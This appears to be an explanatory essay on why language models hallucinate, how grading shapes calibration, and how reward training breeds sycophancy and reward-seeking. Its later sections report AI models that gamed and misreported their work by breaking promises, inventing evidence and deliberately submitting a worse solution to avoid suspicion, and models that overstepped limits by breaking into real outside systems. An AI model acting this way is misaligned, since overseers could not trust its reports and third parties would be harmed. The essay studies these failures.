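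Copying explains only some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, which it probably did not copy from anyone. People call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce them even if the training text contained no errors.

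Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. The judging test mixes valid statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can be used for this because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E possible errors, the model counts as accepting a statement when that probability is above 1/E, and as rejecting it otherwise.

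Every mistake on the test implies that the model will produce errors when it writes:

- If it accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write it.
- If it rejects valid statements that are common in the training text, it gives each of them very little probability. A calibrated model must still produce rejected statements about as often as they occur in the training text. The valid ones can't take up much of that probability, so most of it has to go to errors.

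Adding these together gives:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements it accepts and how often such statements occur in the training text. When the model answers a question, V and E count the valid and wrong responses to it. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a model makes mistakes on 10% of the test and δ is 1%, it will give wrong answers at least 20 − 0.5 − 1 = 18.5% of the time.

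Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model too rarely wrote the statements it accepts, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower its loss, so gradient descent tends to raise them. A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text very poorly. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

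Birthdays are difficult because they follow no pattern, so someone who has learned a million of them still can't work out another. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training text to estimate how often the model will have to guess.

Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 are about people whose birthdays it gives only once. If we shuffle the statements, the chance that the last one is about somebody who isn't in any of the others is 200/1,000, or 20%. The chance that a further statement would be about somebody new is about the same. So if people ask the model about birthdays in similar proportions, about 20% of their questions will be about people whose birthdays weren't in the text.

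When the model guesses a date for one of these people, it will almost always be wrong. According to the theorem, a calibrated model gives wrong answers at least about 20% of the time here, minus corrections that are small when there is a lot of text. With a billion statements, the correction for chance is about half a percentage point. Einstein's birthday doesn't have this problem because so many writers mention it.

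Other errors come from a model's design. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models receive text in chunks, such as "SEE", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. People can fix this kind of error by changing the system, unlike errors caused by missing information.

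None of this makes a model generally unreliable. A false belief about a birthday is a failure to recognise ignorance. A person who had to name a date for every stranger would be wrong just as often, but people can usually decline to answer.

### Why guessing pays

Models can also learn to decline to answer, and developers try to teach them this after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage it. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give partial credit.

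Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Two models each know the answers to 60 of its 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. Even a blind guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. If developers choose models by their scores, they will tend to choose ones that guess.

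Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence level, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when c × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − c) × t, which simplifies to c > t. So answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the stated level. The table shows the results for a model that is 80% likely to be right.

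| Stated confidence level | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

With the level at 75%, the honest model still scores 60, while the guesser scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

The animal that runs from a rustle whenever the chance of a predator is above 1% follows the same kind of rule. If each test states its threshold, a model can adjust its caution to that test instead of being equally cautious on all of them.

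The new scoring helps only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that estimates a 90% chance but is right only 60% of the time will answer at the 75% level and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, so the later training can damage the calibration that the new scoring requires.

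### Does competence require a model of the world?

A system could answer most questions correctly without a coherent picture of its subject. It might have many separate rules that happen to work, as the trained skull network does. Mathematicians can ask whether such a system would be unable to reach some level of ability.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that pursue goals have a world model, meaning knowledge of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The proof shows how to extract this knowledge from an agent's choices alone.

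Imagine a robot with a lever that releases a part 30% of the time. The robot presses a blue or red button, then pulls the lever 100 times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if it gets at most k parts, and if it pressed red, it succeeds if it gets more than k. Red is much the better choice when k is 10, and blue is when k is 50. A competent robot switches from red to blue when k is about 30, so someone who sees only which button it presses for each k can work out how often the lever works. Repeating this for every action and state gives a map of the whole environment.

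The error in each estimated probability is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability, n is the largest number of stages in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the agent's shortfall relative to the best possible agent. An agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. For this agent, if P is 0.3, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when n is 101 and 0.7 points when n is 10,001. More demanding goals therefore require a more accurate model. Similarly, Dalla Riva's theorem implies that a perceiver with more tasks may have to preserve more distinctions.

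The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, the agent must be able to get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities must never change. The agent must also see the current state completely, choose without randomness, and do nearly as well as possible on every goal in a suitable range. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed some goals completely, in an environment with 20 states, and still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error.

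Even under these assumptions, an agent's world model can be inaccurate about rare events. If P is 0.001 and the goals have 101 stages, the error can be more than four times P. Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action don't need a world model at all. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. The agent's choices contain information about its environment, but that information might be only what Plantinga calls an indicator.

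For language models, the theorem's most important assumption is that the agent sees the current state of its environment. A model in pretraining has only text and can't observe what the text describes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and that may choose at random, but the goals still have to concern the environment's real state. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can do as well as possible without knowing the state that produced its observations, and that in the extreme case where every state looks the same, it has nothing to learn.

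This is close to Hoffman's idea of perception as an interface, and it describes pretraining fairly well, since predicting text is a goal about observations. Text contains a great deal of information about the world, so a good predictor has to learn much of it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor learns anything that doesn't affect the text.

A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues shows that a network can predict well with a poor model of the world. They trained a network on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi journeys in New York. The turns it predicted were almost always legal. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same turns from there, but the network often treated them differently. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by its directions, the map included streets that couldn't exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut the network's accuracy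 from nearly 100% to about 67%.

In 2025 they trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' paths very well. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet. The law of gravity implied by its answers was wrong, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used. It had apparently learned something closer to Kepler's descriptions of orbits than to Newton's explanation of them. (Kepler's descriptions are true, so this is a narrower fault than the impossible streets.)

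These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that do well on a wide range of goals, whereas the taxi network failed as soon as it had to take an unfamiliar route. Its success on ordinary journeys was weak evidence of an accurate map because ordinary journeys didn't require one. Vafa and colleagues found that training on random routes produced better maps than training on sensible ones, perhaps because a driver who turns at random visits streets that a good driver would avoid.

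## Systems trained for reward: where the score follows truth and where it does not, 2022 to 2026

Pretraining scores a model against existing text, but in reinforcement learning the score comes from a grader, which may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. How this training affects accuracy therefore depends on how closely the grader's scores follow the truth.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right. Its grader approves 90% of the right answers and also, by mistake, 40% of the wrong ones. The share of answers that earn approval is:

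0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

The model can raise the share of its answers that the grader approves by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If the grader comes to approve 64% of the wrong answers, the share rises to 77%, although the model is right no more often than before. To reach 77% through accuracy alone, the model would have to get 74% of its answers right. Approval also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the proportion of approved answers that are right falls from 69% to 58%.

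Training for approval can go wrong in several ways. Suppose users like to hear that a herbal tea cures infections. The model might come to represent the tea as a cure, which is a false belief. It might go on representing the tea as useless but say that it works, which is a false assertion. Or it might be right about most remedies but sound certain about all of them, so its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. A grader who reads only the answer can't tell a false belief from a false assertion. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because training on more medical facts might correct a false belief but won't help if the model already represents the tea as useless.

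### Flattery and persuasion

Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models tend to tell people what they want to hear. They gave models a short description of a user, then a question on which people disagree. On questions about philosophy and about research on language, the largest model gave the answer that suited the user more than 90% of the time. Models did this even before reinforcement learning, so reward isn't the only cause.

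In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user asked whether it was sure of a correct answer, one early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They also examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for use in training, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

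Developers often train a second network to predict such preferences and use it as the grader. The grader used for Claude 2 scored an answer that endorsed the user's misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the endorsement higher nearly half the time when the correction included a helpful explanation.

If a grader prefers the flattering answer 55% of the time, a system that simply maximises its expected reward will flatter every time, whether or not the user is right. Other ways of learning can produce less flattery. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) mathematically models an agent whose behaviour depends on what people have rewarded over many generations. In every situation, how often the agent does something converges on how often people reward it there, so this agent would flatter 55% of the time, also regardless of whether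 the user is right.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training for human approval also makes wrong answers more persuasive, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge either an answer to a question about a long passage or a short computer program. Training made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The judges accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some trained models invented evidence or defended wrong answers with consistent arguments. The study shows that approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. But the judges were in a hurry and the models are now old, so we can't infer from the figures how often current models mislead people.

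### Better arguments without better judgment

An AI grader can favor answers that sound right even without time pressure. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas, hoping that better arguments would lead to better judgments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each conflicted. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical theories, writing eight answers each time. It then compared its own answers in pairs, and the winners earned more reward.

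The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. On a separate set of arguments, it agreed with people about 93% of the time when they had a strong preference, leaving out pairs where its choice depended on the order it saw them in. When people were nearly evenly divided, it agreed with the slight majority only 55% of the time. Training had mixed effects on its moral judgments:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
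|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After the training, the model was more decisive and sounded more confident, but its judgment had not improved. It flattered people about as often as before and was slightly worse at understanding fables. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and its reward favoured words like "must" more than any other feature of style.

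The loss on fables is only about three percentage points, and a larger model might respond differently. But the gain in consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues showed it four worked examples. It also sided with the storyteller less often, but accepted the user's framing much more often.

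A model can also learn to claim more than it has found. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditor models to investigate other models for hidden faults. They first rewarded the auditors for how concerning their findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established.

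Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. They also used models with nothing planted in them for half of the training cases. This discouraged false alarms, which an auditor rewarded only for finding faults would tend to raise, like the animal that runs from every rustle. After this training, the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more capable Opus 4.6. Haiku's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. So reward can encourage more careful claims if the grader also tests for unjustified ones.

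### Models that side with their grader

A model is reward-hacking when it earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, and reward-seeking when it works out what its grader will reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains that a model can do either without the other. For example, an AI that played a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles because this earned points. This was reward-hacking, although the AI had no concept of reward. A model that decides against cheating on a programming task only because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, but it behaves as its developers intended.

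A model that seeks reward does better if its beliefs about its grader are true. Reward training could therefore make some of a model's beliefs more accurate and its assertions less honest.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what users and developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the motive to please the grader from the motive to please the developer by giving models false beliefs about what the grader prefers. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then uses the quotation marks it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting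 the grader's preference ahead of the developer's. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognise the prompt as a test.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used three questions of programming style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They trained 36 copies of each version and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, though this trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others. Their preferences among the other three authorities changed much less.

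Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
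|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version was very honest when it thought honesty would earn reward, so a good result on an honesty test may depend on what a model thinks the tester wants.

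This is a failure of assertion. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the model plans to make the promise and break it, and describes this as deception. They also cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained access to a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models, each to please a particular authority. The method usually identified that authority, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. On one question of style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model,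 but only from 2 to 15 for the other. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, these results match Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to hack.

The pseudonymous researcher vigji did not find the effect when repeating the experiment on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026). Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. One attempt, made during a training course, doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model or on details of its training.

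Developers can also reward honesty directly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness improved models' behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, got similar results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. The work of Højmark and colleagues complicates these findings, because a reward-seeker would also do well on honesty tests if it thought they rewarded honesty.

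### Selection among behaviours

Reinforcement learning favours some behaviours over others, much as natural selection favours some animals. If one way of answering consistently earns more reward than the alternatives, the odds that the model uses it grow by a roughly constant factor with each round of training, just as the odds that an animal carries a gene grow with each generation if the gene raises fitness by 1%.

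*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this kind from population genetics. Researchers measured how often a model showed a behaviour before reinforcement learning, and how much more reward that behaviour earned than the alternatives. From these two figures they predicted whether training would make a misbehaviour more or less common. They used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise. They set its one adjustable number using a single training run, and its predictions for 318 runs then had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

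In that equation, reward rises quickly when a model's answers to the same question earn very different scores, and stops rising when they all earn the same. Training by reward, like natural selection, needs variation. If a model never admits ignorance, for example, rewarding such admissions has no effect, just as natural selection can't spread a trait that no animal has.

On this view, varied training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a habit that works only for that task or by reasoning about what the grader wants, which works for every task. At the start, each habit appears in 1 attempt in 100, and reasoning about the grader in 1 in 100,000. Behaviour that earns extra reward throughout the run becomes about 22,000 (e^10) times as common relative to behaviour that earns none.

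With only one task, the habit and reasoning about the grader grow by the same factor, so the habit remains 1,000 times as common. If the same amount of training is split equally among ten tasks, each habit earns reward in only a tenth of the run and grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Reasoning about the grader earns reward throughout, so it still grows by a factor of 22,000 and ends up about eight times as common as any one habit.

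*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. Reward-seeking can become dominant if the training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a general mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says they checked it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

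But variety favours anything that is useful in many tasks, including accurate beliefs and real skill. In Berke and colleagues' simulations, agents with many goals usually evolved accurate perceptions for the same reason. Reasoning about the grader has an advantage over doing the task well only where the grader makes mistakes or the reasoning makes success easier, so the prediction depends partly on how good the graders are. It also depends on how often a model already thinks about its grader when training begins, which may partly explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results.

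### Wrong about what was real

In four cybersecurity tests from the same external partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real computer systems of outside organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so these cases look more like bad judgment than dishonesty.

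The models' initial belief that they were in a simulation was reasonable, but a rational reasoner revises its beliefs as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, then makes three independent observations, each ten times as likely if the system is real as if it is simulated. The probability that the system is real should rise from 1% to about 91%. A model that explains away each observation separately, as a detail added to make the test realistic, may never revise that belief.

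Even a model that was still fairly sure it was in a simulation should have been careful. Breaking into a real system can do serious harm, whereas stopping a simulated test to ask a question does very little harm. Like the animal that hears a rustle, the model can take seriously a small chance that the system is real without believing that it is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the faults in reasoning and action as separate problems, attributing the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task.

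Reward training could have encouraged both. A model in training usually acts in artificial environments, where the belief that nothing is real is nearly always true. Doubting that belief would rarely earn reward and might stop the model from finishing its task. A habit of dismissing signs that a situation is real could therefore be reliable in training and fail outside it. This explanation fits the incidents, but four cases can't show that reward training caused the behavior.

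Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious. An automatic first pass found possible signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, about 2%, so in most transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million, which made a search on this scale practical, but it could have missed some cases if it shared the other models' tendency to dismiss signs that a system was real.

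### Where the score checks the truth

In mathematics, a grader can be much harder to fool. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the starting assumptions and earlier results, however persuasive the proof is. In the calculation about approval, this would reduce the share of wrong answers that win approval from 40% to almost zero, so a model could raise its score only by being right.

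In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a Lean version completed a day after the models found it. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions the year before. Neither evolutionary debunking arguments nor doubts about the models' training give a reason to reject the theorem, since anyone can run the Lean checker on the proof. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, because the checker only verifies that the proof establishes the statement as written.

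Tests of computer programs are less secure because they try only some of the possible inputs. A program can pass them all and still be wrong, and a model may find ways to pass without solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

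No program can check whether a research idea is promising. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

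With 92 pairs, random guessing would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several guessing models would do so is higher. So there is little evidence that any of these models did better than guessing. The result below chance may also be luck. But the gap between the best model and people is too large to attribute easily to luck.

The experts' labels are also opinions, and experts can share mistakes. Still, the contrast with mathematics is striking, because OpenAI's models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Evolved minds show a similar pattern, with beliefs best supported on subjects where errors had consequences. A model's skill at proof is therefore weak evidence that it can judge well which research to pursue.

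This matters for developers who want AI systems to do safety research. They can train a model on proofs that a checker verifies, but if they train it to write research proposals that reviewers like, they may get proposals that only sound promising. They could wait to see which proposals lead to good results, but that is slow, and a good idea can fail for unrelated reasons.

### Confidence after reward training

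Even a grader that is always right can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model has evidence that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. It gives answer A with a probability p, and earns 1 point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Its expected reward is:

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs, so these probabilities can indicate how likely an answer is to be right. When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the answer most likely to be right. This training pushes the probability of that answer towards 1, although the evidence for it is no stronger, which helps explain why GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

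A model can also state its confidence in words, but a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does not train it to do so accurately. Rewards based on approval can even encourage overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Jixuan Leng and colleagues, 2024) found that the networks developers use to predict human preferences favoured answers that expressed high confidence, whatever their quality. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists overconfidence among the effects of test grading that rewards guessing.

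Mehul Damani and colleagues tried to repair this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by rewarding accurate confidence as well as right answers. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. It gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty equal to the squared difference between q and that score. If the answer's real chance of being right is c, the expected reward is:

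c − c(1 − q)² − (1 − c)q²

For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the result depends on the stated confidence as follows:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is correct, c. The model therefore does best by reporting its uncertainty honestly. When it does, the expected reward is c², which increases with c, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

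Not every penalty that rewards honest confidence has this second property. Suppose the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with honest confidence. The model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

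On questions that require combining facts from several documents, a model trained with the ordinary reward for right answers had an average gap of about 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The new reward, with its squared penalty, reduced the gap to about 3 points, with almost no change in accuracy. Calibration also improved on kinds of question that weren't in the training, but the remaining calibration errors were much larger there. Damani and colleagues noted that a model could still express high confidence in several answers that contradict each other.

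This repair requires a grader that can determine whether an answer is right. If the grader can judge only whether an answer seems right, the same formula trains the model to predict approval. With the grader that approves 90% of right answers and 64% of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time would earn the most reward by stating an average confidence of 77%.
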